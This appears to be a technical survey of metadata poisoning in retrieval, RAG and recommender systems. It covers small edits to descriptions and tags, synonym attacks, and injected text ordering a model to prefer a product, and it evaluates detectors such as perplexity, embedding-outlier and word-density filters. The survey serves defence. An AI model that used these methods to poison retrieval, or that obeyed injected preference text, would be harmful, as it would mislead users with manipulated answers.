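# Defences against metadata poisoning in retrieval systems

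## How retrieval systems use metadata, and what a small poisoned edit is

Metadata poisoning means deliberately changing the text that describes items in a database to alter what people find there. This text, called metadata, helps people find an item and know what it is, such as a product description, a photo caption, or a film's title or tags. Search engines and recommender systems often rank items by metadata. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a search step, also depends on stored text. A seller may move a listing up the page by changing a few words, and the listing will still read like any other. Defences try to block such a change, detect it, or trace it afterwards. The difficulty depends a good deal on who made the change and how small it was.

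### From text to ranking

Many current systems compare texts by meaning and not only by shared words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a practical guide, describes the steps. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a list of numbers for each token that depends partly on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". A final step, pooling, merges the token lists into one, commonly by averaging them. The merged list has the same length however long the text is. The larger of two English models in IBM's *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) produces 768 numbers, and the smaller produces 384. Systems usually cut long documents into chunks and embed each chunk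 separately.

A user's query goes through the same model, and the system compares the two lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. A query at (3, 4) scores 0.94 against description A at (3, 2) and 0.89 against description B at (2, 1), so A ranks above B.

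This method is fast because the system can embed the descriptions before a query arrives. *ADAPT* (2026), which compares ways of using service descriptions to route a request to one of several services, computes the description embeddings once, so each query needs only a single pass through the model. The drawback is that the model processes the query and the description separately, and the system compares them only at the end. A re-ranker, or cross-encoder, reads both texts together and gives the pair one relevance score. IBM's team notes that re-rankers often do better, but that running one over every pair in a large collection takes too much computation, so systems apply them only to the top results. In tests reported in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), whose models handle images as well as text, an embedding model fetched 100 candidates and a re-ranker then reordered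 them. Walmart's search engine has used re-rankers of this type, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

In a RAG system, the remaining texts go to a language model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), writes this last step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where the answer y depends on the query q, the texts R that the search returned from the collection D, and the instructions P. An edited description can therefore shift the embedding, change what the re-ranker processes, and add its words directly to the language model's prompt. An edit too small to matter at the embedding step may still affect the model's answer.

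Recommenders work in much the same way, except that nobody types a query. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) built a film recommender that used a weighted average of the embeddings of films a person had already rated in place of a query. Their data came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings that also includes titles, genres and tags written by users. About 70% of the films had no tags, so the researchers had a language model write descriptions to fill the gap. Such thin records are common enough to matter, because when an item has only a dozen words of text, changing one word alters a large part of the information the system has about it. Image search that matches queries against captions has a similar weakness, though the caption can still be checked against the picture.

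### Who can change the text

Someone authorised to write a record can also abuse that access. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) named this provider-side poisoning in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*. For example, a seller can rewrite their own product's description without forging anything or breaking in, and the system indexes the new text like any other update.

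An outsider cannot edit existing records but can often add a document. *DenialRAG* (2026), which presents an attack that needs only one document, lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as public entry points, and company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party collections as private ones. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outsider can add text without access to the database, by posting it on a public forum and waiting for a crawler to collect it.

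Research on RAG poisoning has mostly assumed this outsider. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) may add one document per target question but may not modify or delete existing ones. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) justifies its attacker with the example of anyone who can edit a shared wiki page, but its formal model allows only the insertion of new documents. Changing an existing wiki page is an in-place edit, and results on inserted documents do not automatically apply to such edits.

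Attackers may also be insiders, or intruders who have gained an insider's access. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) considers an employee with valid credentials who alters a single dollar amount in official tax guidance. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, also lists insiders and unverified data providers as sources of poisoned data.

These attackers leave different evidence, so no single defence works against all of them. An inserted document has no earlier version, but the defender can compare it with other documents on the same subject and weigh the reputation of its source. A provider's edit can be compared with the earlier version, and usually with the real product or film it describes. Checking a digital signature on that edit achieves little, because the signature would correctly show that the provider wrote the text. The check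 would catch an intruder who lacks the signing key, but Patil points out that an insider who holds the key can change a number, sign the changed document and pass verification. Defending against the insider requires a second source for the same fact, or a log that the insider cannot rewrite.

### The edit budget

To say anything exact about small edits, researchers have to fix what "small" means. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues did so with two limits. Let D be the original description, D′ the rewritten one and |D| the number of words in D. The attacker picks the rewrites that change the exposure of the target items the most, subject to

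H(D, D′) ≤ δ · |D| and Sim(D, D′) ≥ σ.

H measures how many words differ, δ (delta) is the largest share of words that may change, Sim is the similarity of the two embeddings, and σ (sigma) is the lowest similarity allowed. The study set δ at 10% and gave 0.80 as an example of σ, with similarity measured using Sentence-BERT, a widely used sentence embedding model. Under these limits, a seller with a 60-word description may change up to six words.

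An edit can stay above the similarity floor of 0.80 and still change the ranking. In the toy case above, suppose the owner of description B rewrites it so that its embedding moves from (2, 1) to (1, 1). The new text has a similarity of 0.95 to the old one, but its score against the query rises from 0.89 to 0.99, and B now ranks above A. The toy embeddings have two numbers rather than 768, and real edits don't move embeddings so neatly, but the same geometry lets an edit stay close to the old text and still overtake a nearby rival. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that the facts are unchanged. Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 in a passage and measured a similarity of 0.9998 between the two versions.

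It is less clear how well the 2025 experiments kept to their own limits. Nazary and colleagues instructed a language model to alter 10% of the words, but they report no measured similarities for the rewrites. Their printed example starts from an 11-word description, "Wings of Hope lifts spirits in trying times. Courage takes flight." A 10% limit allows one changed word, but the rewrite has 25 words. Their definition is still the clearest statement of the problem, but their ranking results, which varied between models, may partly reflect larger edits than it permits.

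Other studies define a small edit differently. In *Poison-RAG*, the attacker may alter one, three or five tags per film, but not the title or genre. Patil requires only that the shift in the embedding stay below the defender's alarm threshold, however wrong the number is. A detection rate measured in one of these settings is weak evidence of the rate in another.

### Naive detection

Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues write that their edits elude "naive detection", but they did not run a detector. The natural definition of naive detection is a fixed threshold on a single property: the text's fluency, its similarity to the previous version, or the size of the edit.

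Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. A text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives each successive token a probability of one in twenty. Garbled or machine-optimised strings score far higher than ordinary prose. To choose a threshold, the defender typically scores a sample of clean text and sets the threshold near the top of those scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile, for instance, should flag about 1% of clean text, but the actual rate can differ. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested two detectors with thresholds set this way. A perplexity filter flagged 0.3% of clean documents, while a filter for unusual embeddings flagged 10.3%, about ten times the expected 1%.

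An attacker can evade the similarity and edit-size checks by staying within the edit budget. An edit that keeps similarity at 0.80 or above passes every similarity check with a threshold of 0.80 or lower, and one that changes at most 10% of the words passes any size limit of 10% or more. The edit could still fail a fluency check, but a fluent rewrite removes most of that risk. The defender can tighten the limits on similarity or size, but this also catches more honest edits, which are small too (a new price, a corrected spelling, a colour added to the range).

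### Measuring a detector

Two error rates describe that trade. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 edits in a week, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector sorts them as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned edits | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean edits | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is the share of poisoned texts that the detector lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. *CleanBase* (2026), a method for finding malicious documents in a database, uses the other common name, false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of clean texts that the detector wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Someone then has to read 575 flagged texts, of which only 80, about one in seven, are poisoned. Because poisoning is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones.

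A detector's false-positive rate or miss rate is almost meaningless without the other, since a detector can avoid all misses by flagging everything. Yet 12 of the 21 published evaluations of RAG defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

Many detectors output a score, and researchers often summarise the scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold at which the detector flags a text. For example, a detector might score all clean texts below 0.05 and all poisoned texts at 0.90, with a threshold of 0.50. If a new kind of edit lowers the poisoned scores to 0.10, the AUROC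 stays at 1.0 because every poisoned text still outranks every clean one, but the detector now misses every poisoned text. Kumar and Sahaym found nearly this with their own detector, whose AUROC stayed at 0.953 while its miss rate reached 98.6%.

The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries on which the attacker gets the intended result, so it depends on how a study recognises that result. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same answers in two ways, for 100 questions with one poisoned passage each. Without a defence, the attacker's false answer appeared in 60 replies, but a language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it. They also tested TrustRAG, a defence that filters the retrieved passages and resolves conflicts between them. The false answer still appeared in 60 replies, but the judge counted only 11 endorsements, with another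 10 uncertain. TrustRAG therefore removed about two thirds of the successes if only endorsements count, but none if every appearance counts. The two measures differ partly because some replies mention the false answer in order to reject it.

Patil instead uses the same term for the share of altered passages that a defence fails to block, which is a miss rate. Recommender studies often have no answer to score, so they report changes in rank or exposure. One measure in *Poison-RAG* gives an item 1/log₂(rank + 1) points, so first place earns 1, third place 1/2 and seventh place 1/3.

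All these figures are also specific to the attack tested. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can produce much worse results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that most evaluations used non-adaptive attacks.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act when a text arrives, by checking its wording and source before the system indexes it. This check covers in-place edits only if the system treats every update to an old record as a new arrival. A defence can also act in the index, by scanning for near-duplicates, odd embeddings or records changed without permission. At ranking, the system can lower the weight of doubtful sources or drop retrieved passages that fit badly with the rest. At generation, the language model can answer from each passage separately, so that one poisoned passage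 cannot sway the combined result. After a complaint, investigators can trace a wrong answer to the text behind it if someone kept the logs, and OWASP recommends records of retrieval activity that nobody can alter. Where a defence acts is a poor guide to what it achieves. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that researchers had judged re-ranking methods by five or six different kinds of outcome, from leaked text to resistance to poisoning.

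## How much small edits change rankings and answers

A small edit to a stored text can change an item's position in a ranked list, whether the search step returns the text, and the answer the language model gives the user. Studies often count these effects together as one success, but one does not guarantee the next. For example, an edit that moves a film from 31st to 25th among 50 candidates changes its rank, but the film was already a candidate. In a system that passes three passages to the model, an edit that moves a passage from fourth to third gets it to the model, but the answer may stay the same.

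### Moving an item in a ranking

Small rewrites move items, but the attacker had little control over the direction in these experiments. Nazary and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study, the source of the edit budget described earlier. They picked unpopular films to promote and popular films to demote, and had a language model rewrite the descriptions in three ways. Emotional rewrites added words such as "exhilarating" or "lackluster". Borrowing rewrites added phrases from five films in the opposite popularity group. Combined rewrites did both. The recommender then indexed the new text, fetched 50 candidate films for each user by comparing embeddings, and had a language model turn them into a list of up to 20 recommendations. The team ran the experiment with an OpenAI model and again with a model from the open-source Sentence Transformers library.

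The mean retrieval ranks of the targeted films were as follows. Rank 1 is the top of the list, so a successful promotion lowers the number and a successful demotion raises it.

| Description | Promotion, OpenAI | Promotion, Sentence Transformer | Demotion, OpenAI | Demotion, Sentence Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.53 | 21.01 | 25.56 | 26.99 |
| Emotional | 28.65 | 33.00 | 22.80 | 21.69 |
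| Borrowing | 28.54 | 29.23 | 24.66 | 25.13 |
| Combined | 25.16 | 32.16 | 20.60 | 25.91 |

Rewrites meant to promote films worked with the OpenAI model, where the combined rewrite raised them by about six places. With the Sentence Transformer, all three promotion rewrites lowered the films by 8 to 12 places. Rewrites meant to demote popular films raised them by one to five places in all six cases.

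The final recommendations show much the same pattern. The team described each user's tastes to the system with either a fixed template or a summary written by a language model, giving six promotion results per retrieval model. Five of the six improved with OpenAI, but only one did with the Sentence Transformer, and the other five got worse. The best OpenAI result went from 6.50 to 3.00, and the one Sentence Transformer improvement was from 4.92 to 1.00. Only two of the twelve demotion results moved in the intended direction, by 0.15 and 0.04 of a place. Nazary and colleagues write that the combined rewrites degraded popular films the most, but in their figures those rewrites moved the films up in five cases out of six.

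Some of this movement is probably noise. The study does not state how many films it targeted, gives no error ranges, and does not explain how it treated lists from which a targeted film was missing. Means such as 1.00, 3.00 and 7.50 look like averages over a handful of placements. Recall, the share of a user's relevant films that the list contains, also differed between two unattacked runs of the same OpenAI configuration, at 0.0853 in the promotion half of the results and 0.0972 in the demotion half. The largest reported fall in recall, from 0.0972 to 0.0740, is only about twice that gap. The experiment is too noisy to confirm Nazary and colleagues' plausible conclusion that overall accuracy holds up while individual films move. If they are right, recall would be a poor alarm for this kind of attack.

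A seller may not need to predict whether an edit will raise or lower a listing's rank. Anyone who can see where the listing appears could try several rewrites, keep the one that helps and undo the rest. The study did not test this approach. Any system that keeps old versions would have a record of the short-lived edits.

The claim that these edits escape naive detection, which the team never tested, is weaker still. All three printed rewrites of the 11-word *Wings of Hope* description quoted earlier break the 10% limit, which allows a single edit. Counting each inserted, deleted or replaced word as one edit gives these totals:

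| Version | Length in words | Edits | Edits as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 25 | 15 | 136% |
| Borrowing | 27 | 16 | 145% |
| Combined | 16 | 13 | 118% |

The emotional version changes "lifts" to "lift" and inserts 14 words, ten of them in a new closing line about rising above challenges. The borrowing version keeps every original word and adds 16 about a different film, *Cyber Love*. The combined version keeps only "Wings of Hope" and also mentions *Cyber Love*. A length check would flag the emotional and borrowing versions, which more than double the text, and a search for other films' titles would flag the borrowing and combined versions. A very short description exaggerates the problem, since any added phrase is a large share of it. But 15 edits would still be 29% of a 52-word description, the length of one that the same group printed elsewhere.

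That other description comes from *Poison-RAG*, the group's earlier experiment on tags, which had the opposite results. Nazary and colleagues worked with 365 users and 3,079 films. They took each film's new tags either from similar films in the opposite popularity group or from one pool shared by the whole collection. They measured the hit rate separately for popular and little-known films. The hit rate is how often a user's list contained a film that the user had rated.

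Tags chosen film by film demoted popular films modestly. After re-ranking, their hit rate fell from 0.271 to 0.255 with one altered tag and to 0.240 with five. The attack was also supposed to promote little-known films, but their hit rate dropped from 0.076 to 0.030. Tags from the common pool raised the hit rate for popular films, which the attack was meant to lower, to between 0.359 and 0.406. Using the same public film data, the same group found that tag edits could demote films but not promote them, while description edits could promote films with one model but hardly ever demote them. The effect seems to depend heavily on which field changes and which model encodes it. *Poison-RAG* also altered tags across the popular and little-known groups together, while a real seller controls only a few records.

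The researchers also proposed using their generated descriptions and tags as a defence, reasoning that fuller records would be harder to manipulate. They report that this partly protected moderately popular films, which the attack did not target. For popular films, however, altering one tag in the enriched records cut the hit rate after re-ranking from 0.359 to 0.172, a much larger fall than with the original records.

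Newer work studies recommenders in which a language model reads a written list of what someone has bought or read and names the next item. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes such systems as especially vulnerable to subtle changes in item text. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming measurements. The researchers tried to promote five of the least popular items in each of three collections (beauty products, books and video games). They first altered only the titles, using four standard text attacks based on word substitutions, typing errors and stray punctuation, and trained the recommender on the result.

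The hit rate here is how often a target item appeared in a user's top 50. For books it rose from zero to between 0.019% and 0.066%, and for games from 0.084% to at most 0.127%. For beauty products it started at 0.032%, and none of the four attacks raised it noticeably. Zhao and colleagues conclude that minor modifications are not enough to influence these systems. Their own attack rewrites titles more freely and also adds fake users equal to 2% of the real ones. It reached 0.164% for games, 0.093% for beauty products and 0.066% for books, the last no better than punctuation alone. The targets started with almost no exposure, which made them hard to promote, and attacks might have more effect on an item already close to the top 50.

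Like the *Wings of Hope* example, the printed example in this study exceeds the study's own limit on edits. The attack turns "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" into a title that also mentions long wear and a weight of 0.04 oz. For beauty products, the old and new titles must have at least 70% of their distinct words in common. These two share 5 of 11, or 45%. The procedure outputs its best attempt when it runs out of tries, which may be how the title got through. Published attacks do not always keep to the strict limits they state, so a defender should measure the actual edits before relying on a stated limit.

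Studies that manipulate behaviour data instead of text report much larger promotion effects. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) left all item text unchanged and injected fake purchase histories amounting to 1% of the training data. In a warm-up test on one Amazon dataset, this raised the target item's rate of appearing in the top ten by 43 percentage points for users who had just interacted with a chosen popular item. Metadata checks would not detect such an attack, and its success rates are not evidence of how well text edits work.

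### Getting a text retrieved

The best evidence that small edits can change results concerns retrieval. In *The Silent Saboteur*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 100 factual questions, searched against 8.8 million web passages, and 100 controversial topics from the Britannica encyclopedia. Their system passed the three best-matching passages to a language model. For each query, they took a passage outside the top three and replaced a few words with synonyms that brought it closer to the query. On average they changed 3% to 5% of the words, about four or five in a typical passage of 110 to 120 words, and the similarity between the old and new versions averaged above 99%. The edited passage entered the top three for 64% to 66% of the factual questions and 74% to 79% of the controversial topics.

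These edits are well within the 10% budget and the 0.80 similarity floor. They work because the passages already ranked close to the top. For the factual questions, a language model kept writing passages that answered the question until one ranked outside the top three, so the starting passage was already on topic and probably just below the cutoff. For the controversial topics, the researchers tried candidate documents one after another until one got in, which makes the attack look even more effective. The result therefore applies to texts that already compete for the query, and does not show that five synonyms can move an unrelated passage to the top of a collection of millions.

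The attack also depends on knowing how the retriever ranks passages. Song and colleagues trained a stand-in for the retriever on the passages that the real system returned. When they used a cruder stand-in, the share of edited passages that entered the top three fell from 65% to 30% on the factual questions and from 79% to 36% on the controversial ones. Hiding the retrieved passages would make the retriever harder to imitate, but it would also stop honest users from checking the sources.

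Song and colleagues let their attacker add an edited copy of a document but not change an existing one. This restriction makes little difference to the retrieval step, because an embedding model gives a text the same vector whether it is new or revised.

Edits can also push a text out of the search results. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, replaced product texts in an Amazon search collection, indexed the altered versions, and tracked each one through search, re-ranking and the final recommendation. They tested seven attacks, with 200 queries for each of two search methods. Most earlier tests of these attacks gave the altered text directly to the language model, which amounts to assuming that retrieval always succeeds. When Yin and colleagues altered products ranked tenth after re-ranking, about a fifth of them dropped out of the ten that the search step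 returned.

The losses depended on what the attacker added. A fixed block of text ordering the model to prefer the product diluted the words that matched the shopper's query, and only 59% of those products stayed in the top ten. When the added text repeated the query, 95% stayed. These additions are injected instructions and sales arguments, much cruder than the rewrites a 10% budget is meant to cover. Still, the experiment changed existing records in place, which few others do, and a small rewrite involves the same trade-off because words used to persuade the language model no longer match the query.

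### Changing the answer

There is less evidence that small edits change answers, partly because studies define a changed answer differently. An early study, *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), introduced GARAG, an attack that searches for the most damaging typos to add to a document without altering the words of the correct answer. The main experiment put errors in 20% of a document's tokens, which is twice the 10% budget and enough for any reader to notice. An attack counted as successful if the misspelled document matched the query better than the original did and made the model assign a lower probability to the correct answer. GARAG met both conditions about 70% of the time, but an attack could meet both without making the model answer incorrectly.

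The attack affected the replies less than that figure suggests. Cho and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly from the clean document. Averaged over their ten combinations of retriever and model, 67% of replies still matched the correct answer exactly after the attack, and 85% still contained it. Roughly half of the loss in exact matches therefore came from replies that gave the right answer with extra words. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and are now several generations old, and the study's main value today is historical. It showed that surface errors can stop a model from finding an answer in the document it is given, but not that an attacker can choose what the model answers instead.

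Song and colleagues aimed to control the system's answer, and their results can be split into retrieval and answering. On factual questions with the open model Llama 3, the system retrieved the edited passage 65% of the time and, when it did, gave the wrong answer 69% of the time, for an overall success rate of 45%. Across three language models and both factual and controversial questions, the overall rate ranged from 40% to 47%. For GPT-4o, a leading model when the study appeared but an old one now, it was 40% on factual questions and 43% on controversial ones.

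The five synonyms worked mainly by getting the target passages retrieved. Those passages already contained the false answer or the desired opinion before they were edited, and this existing content accounted for most of the remaining effect on the model's answer. When the attack chose synonyms only to improve retrieval, it still succeeded 40% of the time on facts and 44% on controversies. Choosing them to sway the answer as well raised those rates to 45% and 47%.

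Yin and colleagues found a similar divide in product recommendations. Three of their attacks inserted about 30 machine-optimised tokens, and the altered product appeared among the three final recommendations in at most 2.5% of cases. Attacks in which a language model wrote and refined persuasive text succeeded in 40% to 59% of cases. The fixed instruction to prefer the product succeeded in 12% or 18%, depending on the search method, compared with 41% and 46% when the researchers skipped retrieval. One 8-billion-parameter model handled both re-ranking and recommendation, and stronger models may respond differently.

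In these experiments, the attacks that often produced the attacker's chosen answer or recommendation used either text that was misleading from the start or a substantial amount of new text. In principle, a small edit can also work if it changes the fact itself, like the altered tax deduction in Patil's study, because a model that repeats the passage accurately will give the wrong figure.

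## Anomaly detection on a single text

The simplest detectors score one text at a time and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. They don't use the text's earlier version, the item it describes or other texts on the same subject. Some measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable the wording is. Others measure where the text's embedding lies or how often the text repeats words from the user's query. Perplexity and embedding position depend only on the text, so a system can check them before it indexes an update. Detectors that also need the query can run only after the search, and they make each answer slower.

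### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, a language model goes through a text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprise, which is near zero for an expected token and high for an unlikely one. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprise. For a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

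where the sum runs over all n tokens.

Thresholds vary widely between studies. *CPA-RAG* (2025) tested its attack against a filter that used GPT-2, a small language model, and a fixed perplexity cut-off of 100. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) scored every text in the collection with Llama 2 before choosing a cut-off. Different models give different perplexities for the same text, so a cut-off chosen for one model can't be assumed to work for another. The percentile method described earlier avoids an arbitrary cut-off but does not control the miss rate.

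*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, showed how hard it is to choose a single cut-off for different attacks. It tested detectors on about 10,000 altered web passages, each paired with its original. One attack replaced words with synonyms, another put a string of trigger words at the start, and a third inserted a sentence linking the passage to the query. The best GPT-2 cut-off was 56 for the synonyms, 35 for the trigger words and 24 for the linking sentences. A single cut-off of 44, tuned on all three, caught 49% of the altered passages and wrongly flagged 27% of the originals. Its accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

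The synonym attack was the easiest to detect, probably because many of its substitutions were awkward. The filter caught 76% of these attacks but also flagged 27% of the originals. The team applied the same cut-off to search results and measured ranking quality by the reciprocal rank of the relevant passage, averaged over queries and counted only within the top ten. The attacks lowered this score from 0.392 to 0.360, and the filter did more harm, lowering it further to 0.273 because it threw out relevant passages. Tuning the cut-off to protect the ranking raised the cut-off to 472, where the filter removed almost nothing.

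Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled examples. One based on the language model RoBERTa reached 99.8% accuracy on the synonym attack it was trained on and about 50% on the other two attacks. Training on all three raised its overall accuracy to 98%. Such a classifier is useful almost exclusively against attacks that the defender already has examples of.

### Why a few changed words barely move the average

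Suppose a 100-word description, with each word counted as one token, has a mean surprise of 3.00, which corresponds to a probability of one in 20 per word and a perplexity of 20. If a seller replaces three typical words with words that are 20 times less likely, at one in 400, the surprise at each of those three positions rises from 3.00 to 5.99.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprise | 299.6 | 308.6 |
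| Mean surprise | 3.00 | 3.09 |
| Perplexity | 20.0 | 21.9 |

If k of the n words change and each gains Δ in surprise, the mean rises by only (k/n) · Δ, here 3% of 3.00, or 0.09. A changed word can also make the words after it harder to predict. If the two words after each replacement also gain 1.0 in surprise, the perplexity rises to 23.2. The three replacements alone would reach the cut-off of 100 only if each were more than 10²³ times less likely than the word it replaced.

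Scores vary so much among honest texts that a rise from 20 to 22 or 23 does not stand out. In the 2023 benchmark, 42% of the original passages scored below 24 and 17% scored above 56. Some edits produce no rise at all, since a language model may assign a deduction of $65,000 the same probability as one of $15,000.

Scoring only the most surprising words would avoid the dilution, but those words are often legitimate. A brand name or model number can be more surprising than any of the three replacements.

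### Scoring parts of a text

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced RAGuard, which reduces the dilution by splitting each retrieved chunk into halves and comparing their perplexities. A large difference suggests that someone has joined two kinds of writing, such as a machine-optimised string and an ordinary paragraph. The method helps only modestly with small edits. If all three replacements in the example fall in one 50-word half, its perplexity rises from 20 to 23.9 while the other half stays at 20. Many legitimate descriptions vary more than that, for example between an opening sentence and a list of specifications. If the replacements are spread over both halves, most of the difference disappears.

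RAGuard's other test targets poison that reads naturally. It computes the similarity between the query and each retrieved text and flags texts above a chosen percentile, on the assumption that an attacker who wants a text retrieved will make it match the query unusually well. But the best honest answer may also match unusually well. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they gave their RoBERTa classifier the query along with the passage. Its accuracy on single passages rose from 98.0% to 99.4%, but the ranking score fell to 0.345, lower than with no defence, because the classifier had partly learned to recognise relevance and discarded relevant passages.

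A small edit may not produce an unusual match, because it only needs to lift a passage above the one ranked just ahead of it. The passages that Song and colleagues edited probably started just below the top three. Such a passage can enter the results while several unaltered ones still score higher.

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability), described in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), scores individual words. It first finds the tokens that contribute most to the similarity between text and query, using gradients, which measure how strongly the similarity score responds to a change in a token's embedding. It then hides those tokens and uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, to estimate how likely each original token is in its place. It treats abnormally low probabilities as a sign of poisoning.

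GMTP suits small edits better than whole-text perplexity does, because the unchanged words cannot dilute the score. However, it relies on the attacker's words fitting poorly in their sentence, as strings that a program has optimised to match a query do. A synonym chosen to read well has an ordinary probability, which leaves GMTP little to detect. Product text can also cause false alarms, since a brand name is often both the word that best matches the query and one that no model could guess from its neighbours.

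### Outlier distance in embedding space

Another group of detectors ignores the wording and measures how far a text's embedding lies from those of clean texts. The simplest version, one of five that *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) surveys, uses the distance from the centre of the collection:

d(x) = 1 − cos(eₓ, ē),

where eₓ is the embedding of text x and ē is the mean embedding of the whole collection. The idea is that poison written for one particular query may sit away from the bulk of the collection.

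*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) helps explain why poison can match a query and still have an unusual embedding. In its experiments, adding an unrelated text to another text shifted the embedding of the original roughly at right angles to its initial direction. An attacker can therefore attach false information to a copy of the query and keep much of its similarity to the query. The study's defence is for a service provider who has full access to the retriever and screens documents collected from public websites. DRS (directional relative shifts), a detector from the same line of research, measures the shift in each direction and gives more weight to directions in which clean texts hardly vary.

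A small edit is hard to detect with these methods because it barely moves the embedding. In Patil's study, the altered tax passage had a similarity of 0.9998 to the original, so the two embeddings were about 1.1 degrees apart. If the original was at a distance of 0.500 from the centre, the altered passage must be between 0.483 and 0.517. A threshold would flag the altered passage but not the original only by luck. Weighting the directions could help if the edit moves the text in a rare direction, but a changed number or a well-chosen synonym may not do that.

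*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a related check on the length of the embedding vector. It applies to systems that rank by dot product, where a longer vector can score higher. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, so an attacker gains nothing from a longer vector.

Whether a text is an outlier also depends on the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* gives the example of a detector that flags rare words. Words such as "bypass" and "exfiltration" are rare in general text but common in writing about computer security, so the detector can flag a poisoned document in one collection and miss the same document in another. A marketplace would probably need separate thresholds for product categories such as guitars and tax software.

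### Counting the words of the question

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced FilterRAG, which relies on word counts. For each retrieved text, a small language model first answers the user's question from that text alone. FilterRAG then finds the words in the text that closely resemble a word in the question or in that answer, and computes

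Freq-Density = (occurrences of matching words) / (number of distinct words in the text).

It keeps only texts that score below a threshold, 0.2 by default. It targets PoisonedRAG, a widely studied attack that inserts documents (distinct from *Poison-RAG*, the study of film tags). The inserted documents repeat the question so that the system retrieves them, and repeat the false answer to sway the model, so their density is high.

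The choice of threshold has a large effect. The following results are for 100 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries and 8.8 million web passages, with GPT-4 writing the answers:

| Threshold | Poisoned share of the passages used | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
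| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

Without poison, the system answered 85.1% of the questions correctly, and 5% of its answers happened to contain the attacker's answer. Without the filter, the attack succeeded 82.4% of the time. A threshold of 0.2 removes most of the damage, but 0.1 discards so many clean passages that over a third of the answers are no longer correct. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, adds features such as perplexity and trains a classifier on labelled texts, so it doesn't need a hand-set threshold. It reduced attack success to 6%, with 84.9% of answers correct.

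The test favoured the filter, because two of the four passages it received for each question were always poisoned. In a real collection nearly all passages are clean, so wrongly discarding them would matter more. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the PoisonedRAG attack.

Small edits can stay below the threshold because they change few words, which is also why they barely move perplexity. For example, a 100-word passage with 75 distinct words and ten occurrences of matching words has a density of 10/75, or 0.13. Replacing three words that appear only once with repeats of matching words raises the density to 13/72, or 0.18, which is still below the threshold.

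### Poison that reads well

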